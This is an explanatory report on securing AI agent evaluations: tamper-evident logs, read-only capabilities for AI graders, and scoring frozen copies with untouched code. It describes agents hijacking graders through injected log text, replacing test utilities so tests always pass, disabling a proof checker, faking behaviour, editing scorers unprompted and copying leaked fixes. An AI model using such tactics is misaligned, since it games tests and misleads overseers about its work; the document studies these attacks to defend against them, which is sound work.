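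All of this depends on the harness being unable to bypass the proxy. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers put each harness in an isolated network whose only exit was the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. They also gave the harness and the second writer separate database accounts, so neither could write entries in the other's name.

The operator can still rewrite the ledger, because it owns the database. In the study, the best check on the operator was the model provider's own copy of the calls it received. For the first three GPT-5.5 harnesses, the researchers retrieved the copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls, though these matched too. A developer that tests its own model is both operator and provider, so its outside auditor would need another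 check, such as receiving the ledger's fingerprints during the run.

It is also uncertain how well the method works on long runs. The tasks in *Hearsay* lasted at most seven minutes, whereas some of the transcripts METR read after the Hugging Face incident were millions of tokens long. During a longer run, a harness is more likely to summarise old messages, restart or split work among several agents, and each of these steps may need new matching rules.

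Outside coding tests, the second writer could be an existing system, such as the mail gateway in the firm's case. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes that standards require operators to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. The second record should hold only what is needed to reach a verdict, to limit the private data collected.

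### When the second writer loses entries too

If a second writer crashes, it can lose its newest entries, and the remaining hash chain still passes its check. Bindschaedler and colleagues promise only that recorded events stay intact, not that every event reaches their recorder. Delaying each event until its entry is safely on disk can prevent this kind of loss.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested this on a program that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may go ahead. The program saves its decision before it answers. If it cannot save, it gives no decision, and a strictly configured agent does not make the call. Over 70 runs, nearly all with a deliberate fault such as a database crash, a broken network or a full disk, Shaw compared the log with the decisions the agent's side had received. None of the 125,112 decisions was missing from the log.

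For comparison, Shaw changed one setting so that the database confirmed each entry slightly before it reached the disk. Crashes then destroyed seven decisions that agents had already received, at least one in each of five runs. The hash chain still passed its check every time.

This rule makes the system slower and less available. On the laptop used for the tests, one customer's log could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second without long delays. If the company ran all 500 of its tests at once and each agent made a call every ten seconds, the log would need to handle 50 a second, which is close to the limit. Spreading the work over four separate logs roughly tripled the capacity. During a fault, the program refused most requests. A company can accept that in a test, but it may not want a customer's agent to stop. For less risky actions, the system can let the call run and mark it as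 having run without a decision.

Such a log shows what the agent had permission to do, which may differ from what it did. In 287 cases the program recorded a decision that never reached the agent's side, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's side would have stopped waiting. An auditor who reads every "allow" as a completed action would count actions that never ran. Auditors therefore need to compare the log with a record of effects, such as the ledger's list of changed files. Shaw also assumes that the operator is honest and that every tool call passes through the program, so the guarantee does not cover an agent that bypasses the program.

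### Estimating what every log missed

When a system has several logs but none is reliable, it may still be possible to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them, using a method biologists developed to count animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch are marked. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applies this method to agents by comparing their activity logs with the end state, meaning the files, database entries and sent messages that remain after the run.

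The estimated number of actions that left no trace in either is

missing = (end state only × logs only) / both.

Suppose 200 actions appear in both the logs and the end state, 100 only in the logs and 10 only in the end state. The end state shows 200 of the 300 logged actions, or two-thirds. If it also shows two-thirds of the actions that the logs missed, then the logs missed 15 actions, and 5 of those appear in neither source. The formula gives the same answer: 10 × 100 / 200 = 5.

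Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that forward the logs. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in no log or end state. The method gives a range that should contain the true total 95% of the time, and it did so in 269 of 277 runs. This count leaves out 23 of the original 300 runs because they failed timing and equipment checks, mostly around times when the laptop went to sleep or ran low on battery. Counting all 23 as misses would give 269 of 300, too few to show that the method met its target of 90%.

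Without the end state, the two activity logs gave a range that contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had removed the same actions from both. Two logs that share a connection or a storage service are therefore poor checks on each other, even if different programs write them.

The estimate is reliable only under six conditions:

- No trustworthy counter already numbers every action. If one does, its last number is the total.
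- Entries in different logs can be matched exactly, by an identifier that the model cannot change.
- At least two logs itemise the actions on every route an agent can take, and neither loses a whole batch at once.
- One of the records is of a different kind from the others, as the end state is.
- The actions that the logs lost are as likely to show in the end state as the ones they kept.
- The margin of error allows for losses that come in blocks, as they do in an outage.

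A company cannot tell from the estimate whether the conditions hold. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose one-fifth more of the actions that the end state could not show. The range then contained the true total only 18.7% of the time, but it was barely wider than before. A company therefore has to check the conditions by reviewing how its logs work.

An agent that wanted to hide something would probably break the fifth condition by choosing actions that leave little trace in the end state. Theodoro's main experiment did not include such an agent. Even a good estimate gives only the number of missing actions. If it suggests that five are missing from the company's tests, the company has reason to look for the gap in its logging, but it still doesn't know whether one of the five switched off a test.

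## Giving the verifier authority to read and nothing else

Even a complete and true log must be protected from the verifier that reads it. The company's permission table allows the verifier only to read, but something has to enforce the table. The usual method is to create an account for the verifier and set file permissions for that account. This method has weaknesses when the verifier mostly reads text from the party it judges. An older, less common method based on capabilities avoids most of these weaknesses.

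### Access lists and capabilities

Most computers control access by keeping, for each file, a list of the accounts that may read or write it. When a program tries to open a file by name, the operating system checks that file's list for the program's account. A capability is more like a ticket that the program itself holds. *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts*, an introduction to the subject, describes a capability as a data structure containing an identifier for one object, such as a file, and a set of rights to use it.

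Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, in a design for a hypothetical operating system that would run many people's programs at once. Each running computation has a numbered list of capabilities. If a program asks to read item 3, the system finds the object and the rights in the third entry of that program's list. A program has no way to refer to an object that is not on its list. Programs can't forge capabilities either, because the system keeps the lists and the programs handle only the numbers.

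Access lists and capability lists can both be shown in a table whose rows are programs and whose columns are files. An access list is a column, and a capability list is a row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two methods are still not equivalent, because the table leaves out how programs refer to files and how rights change over time.

| Question | Access lists | Capabilities |
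|---|---|---|
| Does a reference to a file include the right to use it? | No, names and rights are separate | Yes |
| Can each run of a program have its own rights? | Not usually, because rights belong to accounts | Yes |
| Must a program choose which of its rights to use? | No, the system applies whatever the account has | Yes |
| To whom can a program pass a right? | Depends on the system | Only to programs it can already reach |

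To grade its 500 logs using access lists, the company would need either 500 accounts or one account that can read every log. With capabilities, it can instead start 500 copies of the same grader and give each one access to a single log.

Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for rights that a program exercises without selecting them. They compare it to a building whose doors open by themselves when the right person walks up. A verifier with ambient authority might use a right by mistake, or because somebody else suggested it.

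Some systems represent a capability as a secret string, such as a web link that lets anyone who has it open a document. A grader that received such a string could copy it into its verdict, and any reader of the verdict could then use it. Keeping the capability in the operating system's own list is safer for a language model, because the model's output is text.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

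Hardy's 1988 note *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. Customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. A customer could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that folder.

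The billing records were in the same folder. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging information there. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and Tymshare lost the billing records.

Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and Tymshare. The compiler was supposed to use the customer's authority to write the debugging file and Tymshare's to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for each. The code was correct when its author wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare added the permission for the folder.

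The obvious repairs did not work well. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files in the folder exposed, and banning the whole folder could have blocked legitimate requests. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

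In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply a capability for the debugging file instead of its name. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler access to it.

A grader that runs under the company's account is in the compiler's position. Its authority comes from the company, but many of the file names it handles come from the log, and the agent may have chosen them. Suppose the grader's instructions are to save its notes in the agent's output file, and the agent has written in the log of task 137 that its output file is the log. The grader then follows its instructions correctly and overwrites the log with its notes, which the operating system allows because the company's account has permission.

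Unlike the compiler, a language model is also vulnerable to prompt injection. Kodathala tested 15 models against eight attack scenarios that drew on a published study of real agents. The models that completed the evaluation refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. The aiAuthZ gateway runs on a separate machine and checks each tool call against the permissions of the user who sent the last verified message. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded with any of the 15 models.

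The gateway prevents actions beyond the user's authority, but not deception. Kodathala acknowledges that it offers much less protection when the harmful action falls within that authority. If the company is the user and has permission to edit its own logs, a deceived grader working for the company may have that permission too. The company therefore has to give the grader less authority than the company has.

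### Making a capability weaker

Attenuation means deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one. Cohen and Jefferson, in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*, describe how this worked in Hydra, an experimental system built at Carnegie-Mellon University in the 1970s. A program that shares a capability there can attach a mask, which is a list of the rights to keep. The recipient gets

R′ = R ∩ M,

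where R is the set of rights in the original, M is the mask and R′ contains the rights that appear in both. If the company's capability for the log allows reading, writing and deleting, and the mask contains only reading, the grader can only read. The grader may pass its capability to a helper program with any mask it likes, but the helper can't gain the right to write, because the grader's own capability doesn't include it.

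In Hydra, certain trusted programs could regain rights that a caller had removed, because they needed those rights to do their work. Cohen and Jefferson give the example of a user who urgently needs a listing of a file that took a long time to build, and then learns that the listing program has a bug that may erase the file. Making a copy first would be no safer, since the copying program may have the same bug. Hydra solved this with a general right to modify. Every operation that changed anything required this right as well as its own specific right, and no program could regain the right to modify once a caller had removed it.

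A verifier with read-only access to one object can still alter records if that object contains writable capabilities for others. Suppose the company stores its 500 logs in a folder and gives the grader a read-only capability for the folder. The folder contains a capability for each log, and these allow writing because the harness needed to write. The grader can read the folder, take out the capability for task 137 and edit that log. This does not violate the read-only restriction, which applies only to the folder itself.

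A verifier's read-only access has to be transitive, so that everything it reaches through a read-only object is also read-only. In Hydra, a capability fetched through one that lacked the right to modify lost that right as well. EROS, a later system that redesigned KeyKOS, had a restriction called "weak" for the same purpose. Shapiro (2004) explains that anything a program fetches through a weak capability becomes both read-only and weak, so the restriction continues however many steps the program takes. The University of New South Wales' *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002) lists a formal proof of confinement among EROS's features. Confinement concerns whether the system can keep a program from passing things outside the limits set for it.

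Ordinary file systems have a similar problem. On Unix-like systems, permission to write to a folder controls whether an account can add, rename or remove files there, while each file's own permissions control whether the account can edit its contents. Making the log folder read-only therefore prevents the grader from deleting the log of task 137 but not from emptying it. The company must also set permissions on the files and check for links that lead out of the folder.

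A log can also contain text that gives the grader more than read access. If one of the agent's tools printed an access token during task 137, the log contains the token, and a grader with an internet connection could use it to change whatever the token gives access to. The harness could remove tokens before it writes each entry, but this would make the log less complete. Denying the grader a general internet connection also prevents it from using the tokens, without removing anything from the log.

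### Two ways to set up the same grader

The quickest way for the company to set up its grader is to give the model a shell, which can run any command, the path to the log folder, and the company's own credentials. The company instructs the model to read the log of task 137 and save a verdict.

The safer set-up takes more work. A small program, the launcher, handles everything that needs the company's authority:

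1. The launcher opens the original version of the log for reading. The operating system returns a handle, a reference to the open file that the program can use without knowing the file's name.
2. It opens a channel to the verdict store. The channel accepts one message of limited length, labels it with the number of the run, and closes.
3. It starts the grader under an account with no permissions for the company's files, in a container with no network connection.
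4. It gives the grader the read handle and the channel.

The model inside the grader has two tools, one that returns part of the log and one that submits the verdict. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the grading program also needs a connection to them, and a relay can restrict that connection to the one service. A monitor would need a handle to a log that is still growing and an alarm channel that stays open during the run.

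The table lists what each grader could do if text in the log took complete control of it.

| Action by the hijacked grader | Shell, path and company credentials | Read handle and verdict channel |
|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete the log of task 137 | Yes, unless write-once storage refuses | No |
| Upload an altered log under the same name | Yes | No |
| Read or change the other 499 logs | Yes, with the same exception for changes | No |
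| Replace verdicts on other tasks | Yes | No |
| Change the tests or the grading instructions | Yes | No |
| Leave a program running after grading ends | Yes | No, if the launcher shuts down the container |
| Send the log to an outsider | Yes | Not directly, but it can copy passages into the verdict |
| Mislead whoever reads its reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse to finish | Yes | Yes, until a time limit |
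| Give task 137 the wrong verdict | Yes | Yes |

A hijacked grader with the shell could change the entire score, while one with the handle controls only its own verdict. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the same agent produced all 500 logs and could put the same text in each, which might hijack every grader. But the logs would still be intact, so the company could grade them again with a different model.

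The launcher still has the company's authority, so it must not become another confused deputy. It should take file names from the company's list of runs and never from the log. It doesn't need to interpret the log's text, so that text has little chance to influence it. A short program with fixed steps is also much easier to check than a language model.

Instructions cannot replace the launcher. In the assistants that Pirch and colleagues examined, later text could override any security rules in the guidance files. They compare the model to an untrusted user and the harness to the part of an operating system that decides what that user may do.

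### Building it on existing systems

The company does not need a specialised operating system. On Unix-like systems, a program uses an open file through a file descriptor, which Miller and colleagues consider nearly equivalent to a capability. Each descriptor refers to one file, and one opened only for reading cannot be used to write to it. One difference is that an access list, rather than another capability, controls the channel through which programs pass descriptors to each other.

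Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system, brings descriptors closer to true capabilities. A program can remove rights from a descriptor and then enter a mode in which it can no longer open files by their ordinary names. In the example, the launcher would limit the log's descriptor to reading, and the grader would enter this mode before it read the first line. *Comparing capability systems*, an online discussion, lists Capsicum in a line of systems that runs from Dennis and Van Horn's design through KeyKOS and EROS. It also lists seL4, a small operating-system kernel that uses capabilities to control access to memory and communication. Engineers have proved mathematically that seL4's code matches its specification, so it would suit an operator that doesn't want to rely on a large, unproven kernel. For most companies, moving a grader to seL4 would probably take more work than the benefit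 justifies.

Whichever system the company uses, a read handle protects the log only if the grader has no other way to reach it. If the grader still runs under the company's account, it can bypass the handle and open the file by name. Cohen and Jefferson describe the same limit in Hydra, where removing the right to modify from one capability offered no protection against a program that already had another capability for the same object.

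Kodathala saw this happen with two agent harnesses. Each was connected to the external gateway, but its built-in tools for running commands, opening files and using the web were still switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. Nobody had hijacked the gateway or found a flaw in it. The company should therefore list every tool its grader has and switch off any the grader doesn't need, including those that came with the grading software.

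Containers can have a similar gap. An operator can attach the log folder to a grader's container at a second path and make that path read-only, but the original path remains writable, according to Debian's manual for the Linux command that does this. A grader confined to the second path can't use the original, but any program outside the container with permission to write still can. The command also attaches the folder before making it read-only, so the launcher should start the grader only after both steps have finished.

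### When "read-only" access allowed changes

Companies often rely on a product's own label for read-only access. In several documented cases, that access allowed changes.

In November 2024, Anthropic released a connector that was meant to give AI models read-only access to PostgreSQL databases. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) showed that a query could escape the read-only restriction and, if the database account had sufficient privileges, delete every table. A researcher had reported the flaw eight days after the release. Anthropic corrected the source code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but did not update the published package, which people were still downloading about 21,000 times a week in August 2025.

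Datadog Security Labs recommends a database account with restricted privileges, which would have prevented the unauthorised writes. Such an account would not have stopped one caller from changing the settings of a shared connection so that other callers' queries failed. Besides blocking the escape, the patch therefore closes the connection after every query. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the connector, released the patch in April 2025.

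AWS found a similar fault in its own PostgreSQL connector. The connector checked each query against an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, so a crafted query could change data. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) announces a corrected version, 1.1.7, and recommends, as the strongest control, a database account with only the privileges the connector needs. The database then enforces the limit on every query. If the company keeps its logs in PostgreSQL, the grader's connector should use an account that can read the log tables and do nothing else.

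Many monitoring tools for Kubernetes, which runs containers across groups of machines, collected performance data using a permission limited to "get" requests, which normally only read. According to Kubernetes (2026), researchers showed early that year that this permission was enough to run commands in any container on the machines a tool could reach, and that the commands could go unlogged. In the company's test, a hijacked monitor with this permission could have changed the files in the agent's container without leaving a log entry.

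According to Helton, the Kubernetes project closed a report of the problem because the permission was working as intended. Helton counted 69 affected Helm charts, which are packages for installing software on Kubernetes. The remedy is a set of narrower permissions that let a tool read performance data but not run commands. They became a permanent feature in version 1.36, in April 2026. The old permission still works after an upgrade, so the company has to replace it to make an existing tool safe. The project's guidance advises against granting the old permission even for "get" requests.

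Linux can change a disk even when someone opens it only for reading. The operating system has to mount a disk before anyone can read its files. Chinner (2024), in *Modification of block device by R/O mount*, explains that a read-only mount prevents users from changing files, but the file system itself may still write to the disk, for example to complete changes that were under way when the computer stopped. If the company fingerprints a disk from task 137 and a grader then mounts it, the fingerprint may no longer match, even though nobody has edited a file. The operator can avoid this false alarm by setting the device itself to read-only before mounting it.

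The connectors failed to enforce a limit they were supposed to. The Kubernetes permission and the Linux mount worked as their developers intended, but people misunderstood what "read-only" covered. A company can reduce both risks by restricting access as close to the stored data as possible, in the database account, the file handle or the disk device. It can then test the restriction by trying to make a change through the grader's own access.

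### Taking access back

A common objection to capabilities is that nobody can take them back. The company can remove the grader's account from an access list, but the grader holds the capability itself and may already have passed it to another program.

Miller and colleagues answer with a method that David Redell described in 1974. The company gives the grader a capability for a small forwarding program instead of one for the log itself. The forwarder passes each request on to the log, and the company keeps a separate capability for switching the forwarder off. After the company switches it off, the grader still has its capability, but its requests no longer reach the log. The same is true for any program that received the capability from the grader, because its requests go through the same forwarder.

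In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro explain why earlier researchers had "proven" that capability systems could not do this. The earlier analyses considered only the arrangement of access rights and left out other ways of controlling access, such as a program that stands between the holder and the object.

Some critics found this answer too convenient. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, a mailing-list post named after the paper, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter, who thought the paper excellent in places but complained that it met objections by extending the capability model. Gutmann (2015), in a reply with the same title, argued more harshly that well-chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" almost any myth, whether or not the solutions work in practice.

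That criticism is partly valid for large systems, in which thousands of programs exchange capabilities. It matters less for a grader that reads one log and then stops. The operating system discards a process's handles when the process ends, so the company can revoke the grader's access by ending its process, as long as the grader could not pass its handle to anything else. Hydra similarly let a caller lend a program a capability that the program could not store and that disappeared when the program finished. A forwarder is more useful for a monitor that runs for weeks, because the company can cut off access to one log without stopping the monitor.

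Neither method can take back information the grader has already read, and the grader may have copied parts of the log. Cohen and Jefferson note that restricting the sharing of a capability does not prevent a program from copying the data into a new object and sharing that object. The company therefore has to limit what the grader can send out while it is running, which is one reason for the short verdict channel.

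Access lists are better than capabilities for showing who has access. An auditor can find out who could read the log of task 137 in March by checking the list and its history. Capabilities are spread among the programs that hold them, so the launcher should record every handle it gives out, with the run, the grader and the time.

The company's design uses both methods: access lists protect the stored logs, and a handle limits the grader. Hardy warns that systems that add capabilities to older mechanisms have sometimes had the disadvantages of both. The main danger in this design is that the grader keeps an account's permissions as well as its handle, so the launcher starts it under an account with no permissions for the company's files.

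### Verifiers that need to run code

Some checks, such as the login test for task 137, need more than reading. For these, the launcher can give the grader a disposable copy of the agent's files to change and run, while the original stays read-only. Cohen and Jefferson proposed the same solution for a listing program that would reorganise a file before printing it. They considered it a disadvantage that the program could not keep its improvements, but a grader does not need to keep its changes.

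Using a copy can still change the original. In Hydra, a copied object contained the same capabilities as the original, so a program could have used them to change the original's parts. Hydra therefore used separate rights for the copy and for the objects it pointed to, so a program could be allowed to change only the copy. A copied application has the same problem if its settings still contain the address and password of the original database, because the grader's login attempt would then appear in the original records. The copy needs its own database and must not contain credentials for the original.

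## Grading a frozen copy with code the agent never touched

Giving a grader a disposable copy protects the original, but the copy may include the agent's tampering. Suppose the agent in task 137 has replaced the program that runs the tests. If the company copies the whole container, running the tests in the copy will give whatever results the agent's program produces. The company therefore has to control when it takes the copy, what goes into it and where the scoring code comes from.

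### The procedure, step by step

The company needs two copies. It stores the first, the frozen copy, as evidence, and the grader works on the second.

| Step | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop every process the agent started | A background script changes files during the copying, so the copy mixes two states |
| 2. Copy the log and the agent's final files | The tests overwrite the only evidence |
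| 3. Fingerprint this frozen copy and keep the fingerprint out of the grader's reach | Nobody can show later that the evidence is the same as before grading |
| 4. Open a second copy in a fresh environment | Tools that the agent replaced take part in the scoring |
| 5. Fetch the scoring code and hidden tests from storage the agent never reached | The agent may have edited the tests or read the answers |
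| 6. Score the work, and count a crash as a failure | Work that crashes the tests may pass |
| 7. Save the verdict and destroy the environment | Leftover files or processes affect the next test |
| 8. Fingerprint the frozen copy again and compare | A grader that somehow reached the evidence could have changed it unnoticed |

Stopping the agent's processes can cause an honest repair to fail, because the verifier receives only the copied files and no running programs. Harbor warns of the same limitation in its own separate sandbox. If the agent repaired the login page but started the web server by hand, the server won't be running in the fresh environment, and the repair could fail. The instructions for task 137 therefore need to state which files the grader will receive and how it will start the application.

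The fresh environment matters because tests depend on many other programs. *Who Grades the Agent* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which the agent replaces a download utility. The test set-up later uses that utility and gets a modified test runner that always reports success.

Their own framework, SplitBench, follows most of the procedure above. After the agent's environment stops, SplitBench lists and fingerprints every file the agent changed in its designated work folders, then adds those files to a clean copy of the task's original environment. The replaced utility is outside those folders, so it never reaches the tests.

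SplitBench also gives each test, or each group of tests that belong together, its own environment. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to write a program that works in both Python and C. The original tests run the Python side first, and that code can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer. This attack fails when the tests run in separate environments.

### Write blockers, disk images and drives that change themselves

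Investigators who examine a suspect's disk follow a similar procedure. They connect the disk through a write blocker, which allows reads and blocks writes. Then they make a disk image, a copy of every bit on the disk, and calculate a hash of both the disk and the image. If the hashes match, the copy is exact. The investigators then analyse the image instead of the disk.

This method assumes that a disk stays the same when nobody writes to it, but a solid-state drive may not. Its controller moves data to spread wear and clears space left by deleted files. Coastal Carolina University's *SSD Forensics* warns that the drive may change its internal state whenever it has power, even behind a write blocker, which can refuse only commands from outside the drive. Bell and Boddington (2010) asked in the subtitle of *Solid State Drives* whether such drives were "the beginning of the end" for the forensic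 recovery methods of the time.

Teague and Black (2017), in *Evidence Verification Complications with Solid-State Drives*, measured how long the changes last. They filled four Samsung drives to 90% of capacity, deleted files until the drives were a quarter full, and filled them again to half. They then hashed each whole drive repeatedly in four rounds, two lasting two hours and two lasting ten. In all 16 tests, the second hash differed from the first. In seven, the hash repeated at least once, as if the drive had settled, and then changed again. The eight ten-hour tests suggest that the drives settle within about an hour and a half, although the paper gives another drive's final hash for one of them, evidently by mistake.

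The study shows that an early hash of such a drive can be unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Teague and Black connected the drives without a write blocker, and their published steps do not include unmounting the drives before hashing. The operating system may therefore have caused some of the early changes by finishing delayed writes.

The company can mostly avoid the problem by fingerprinting individual files, because a file's contents stay the same when the controller moves its data. The company needs an image of the whole drive only for special purposes, such as recovering files the agent deleted. In that case, it should fingerprint the image and use the image, not the drive, for all later comparisons.

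### What the grader's copy should contain

Scoring in a fresh environment helps most against an agent that doesn't know how the scoring works. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested this on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They asked Claude Opus 5 to get full marks without doing the work, first with the original scoring, then with the scoring in a separate container, and finally after a weaker model had repeatedly attacked and repaired each task's scoring.

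| What the attacker knew | Original scoring | Separate container | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The scoring code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation alone made almost no difference once the attacker could read the scoring code, partly because Zeng and colleagues' first version copied too much, typically the agent's whole working folder. In one task, which involved repairing an astronomy library, the agent could put its own tests in that folder, and they replaced the real ones in the fresh container. The first fix was to copy only the file that the agent had to repair. Even after all the fixes, nearly two-thirds of attacks by attackers who could read the scoring code succeeded, so a company should not assume that a fresh container makes it safe to publish that code.

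An agent can also put an attack in the one file that the grader has to accept. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The agent's file included a setting that switched off the final check. A separate verifier rebuilt the project from scratch, as intended, and still gave the proof full marks.

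Zheng and colleagues examined 178 sets of task files in which agents had attempted or carried out exploits, to determine which kinds of exploit a separate verifier environment would have blocked. For four kinds of weakness, including leaked answers and agents' control over the scoring files, a separate environment would have protected 82–95% of the affected tasks. It would not have helped with scorers that treat a failure as a pass, or with tests that do not capture what the task requires. These percentages come from an analysis of past runs, not from rerunning the agents.

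The grader's copy should therefore contain only what the task requires, while the frozen copy should contain everything. If the agent changed the tests for task 137, the grader doesn't need the changed tests, but an investigator will want to see them.

### Running the agent's code without showing it the answers

A grader often has to run the agent's code, and that code can then read or change anything in the test environment. Houlamy and colleagues therefore keep the expected answers outside that environment. In one of their tasks, the agent must extend a small scripting language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". SplitBench sends the expression to the test environment without the answer. A small program there runs the agent's code and returns the result, and a trusted grader outside compares it with "ace". Code that takes over the test environment can return any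 values, but it passes only if they are correct.

AI agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, at a median cost of about $10 per task. Most of the other tasks either set a speed target or needed something that a copy of files cannot provide, such as a running service. SplitBench and the original graders agreed on 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In five of the 18 disagreements, the tests had crashed and the original grader had counted them as passed.

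Houlamy and colleagues then told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each converted task without solving it. The model could read the scoring code but not the expected answers. It succeeded in 42 of 168 completed attempts, but none of those successes exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself.

| Why the attack passed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The task's own tests were too weak | 33 |
| The answers were already public | 5 |
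| The agent's code faked the required behaviour | 3 |
| The conversion contained an error | 1 |

One of the weak tests only checked whether a file contained the right number, so an attacker could pass by writing every number below ten million to the file. The researchers had told the model not to attack the container or the network controls, so these results do not show how well those would withstand an attack.

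In one of the three faked solutions, the agent was supposed to make a library reject input containing line breaks. It left the library unchanged and took over the program that runs the tests, so that this program checked for line breaks and reported a rejection. An agent could fake the login repair in task 137 the same way, because it is easy to guess that an empty password should be refused. Hiding the answer gives little protection when the answer is obvious, so the company should also have a grader read the repaired code.

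Some evaluators still grade in the agent's own container, which avoids having to decide what to copy. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) does this for 60 open-ended engineering tasks. An AI grader reads the transcript, runs the code and sometimes opens the application in a browser. To limit the risk, the evaluators copy in the scoring criteria only after the agent finishes, restrict the network for both agent and grader, show the grader every change the agent made to the code, and record signs of tampering. These safeguards depend partly on somebody noticing the tampering, whereas a fresh environment excludes much of it.

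### What locking the scorer achieved in an experiment

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested two protections separately: scoring with clean code from outside the agent's workspace, and blocking access to the test data while the agent trains its model. The agents trained models to predict credit risk, classify images and judge whether a text is positive or negative. The agents themselves ran on two small language models, TinyLlama (about 1 billion parameters) and a version of Qwen (about 7 billion).

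The researchers first ran scripted attacks 120 times for each model at each level of protection. They then ran ordinary agents 240 times for each model and level. They asked these agents to improve the score but did not tell them to cheat. The results were the same for both models.

| Protection | Scripted attacks on the scorer that succeeded | Scripted attempts to read test data that succeeded | Ordinary runs with a false score |
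|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Clean scoring code | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither protection makes up for the lack of the other. The zeros for clean scoring code follow from the design, since the system ignores the agent's edited scorer and calculates the score itself. The more informative result is that ordinary agents edited the scorer in half their runs without being told to.

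That rate of one half may reflect one agent design more than agents in general. The ordinary runs were split evenly between two designs, which Atinafu and Cohen call "naive" and "instruction". If one always edited the scorer and the other never did, the rate would be exactly half for both models. This is only an inference, because Atinafu and Cohen do not give a rate for each design and 0.5 may be a rounded figure. But it is a simpler explanation than two models of such different sizes both happening to edit the scorer half the time.

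None of the ordinary agents appeared to read the test data during training. But the logging could miss files opened by a separate program, so it may have missed some attempts.

In control runs, an inactive agent changed nothing, and the system never flagged it for cheating. In 11 of the 240 control runs without any protection, the reported score still differed from the reference score. A difference between the two scores is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering.

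Locking the scorer increased the median running time by 25–31% for ordinary agents. With both protections on, the increase was about 2% for inactive agents. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the ordinary agents' extra rounds of evaluation, each of which triggered more trusted checks. A company that scores each run only once, at the end, might therefore see a smaller increase than 25–31%.

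### What happened when Cursor closed the leaks

A locked scorer doesn't help if the agent can look up the solution. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, compared its ordinary harness with a stricter one on tasks drawn from old public bugs. The stricter harness removes the project's history before the agent starts, restores it only for scoring, and blocks the internet except for approved sources of software packages.

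| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

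An AI auditor also read 731 of Opus 4.8 Max's runs on SWE-bench Pro, without knowing which had passed. It found that the model had copied a published fix from the web in 57% of runs and taken one from the project's history in 9%. It judged that the model had retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful runs.

If 63% of the successes used a retrieved answer, those successes account for about 55 of the 87.1 points, but the score fell only 14.1 points under the strict harness. Assuming the whole drop came from those tasks, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of them without the leak.

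Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it competes with other sellers of coding agents. Jain uses the results to explain why the company prefers benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But Cursor's own model lost the most on SWE-bench Pro, which makes it less likely that the company chose the set-up to favor itself. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) also describes a study from East China Normal University and two other Chinese institutions in which one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points after the researchers closed the leaks.

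The size of the drop depends on details that another evaluator might not share. Cursor's copies of the tasks predated an official fix that removes later project history. The agents also tried to find answers more often when their prompt told them to work without stopping. Part of the drop may also come from blocking legitimate pages, as with the filters in *Glasseek*.

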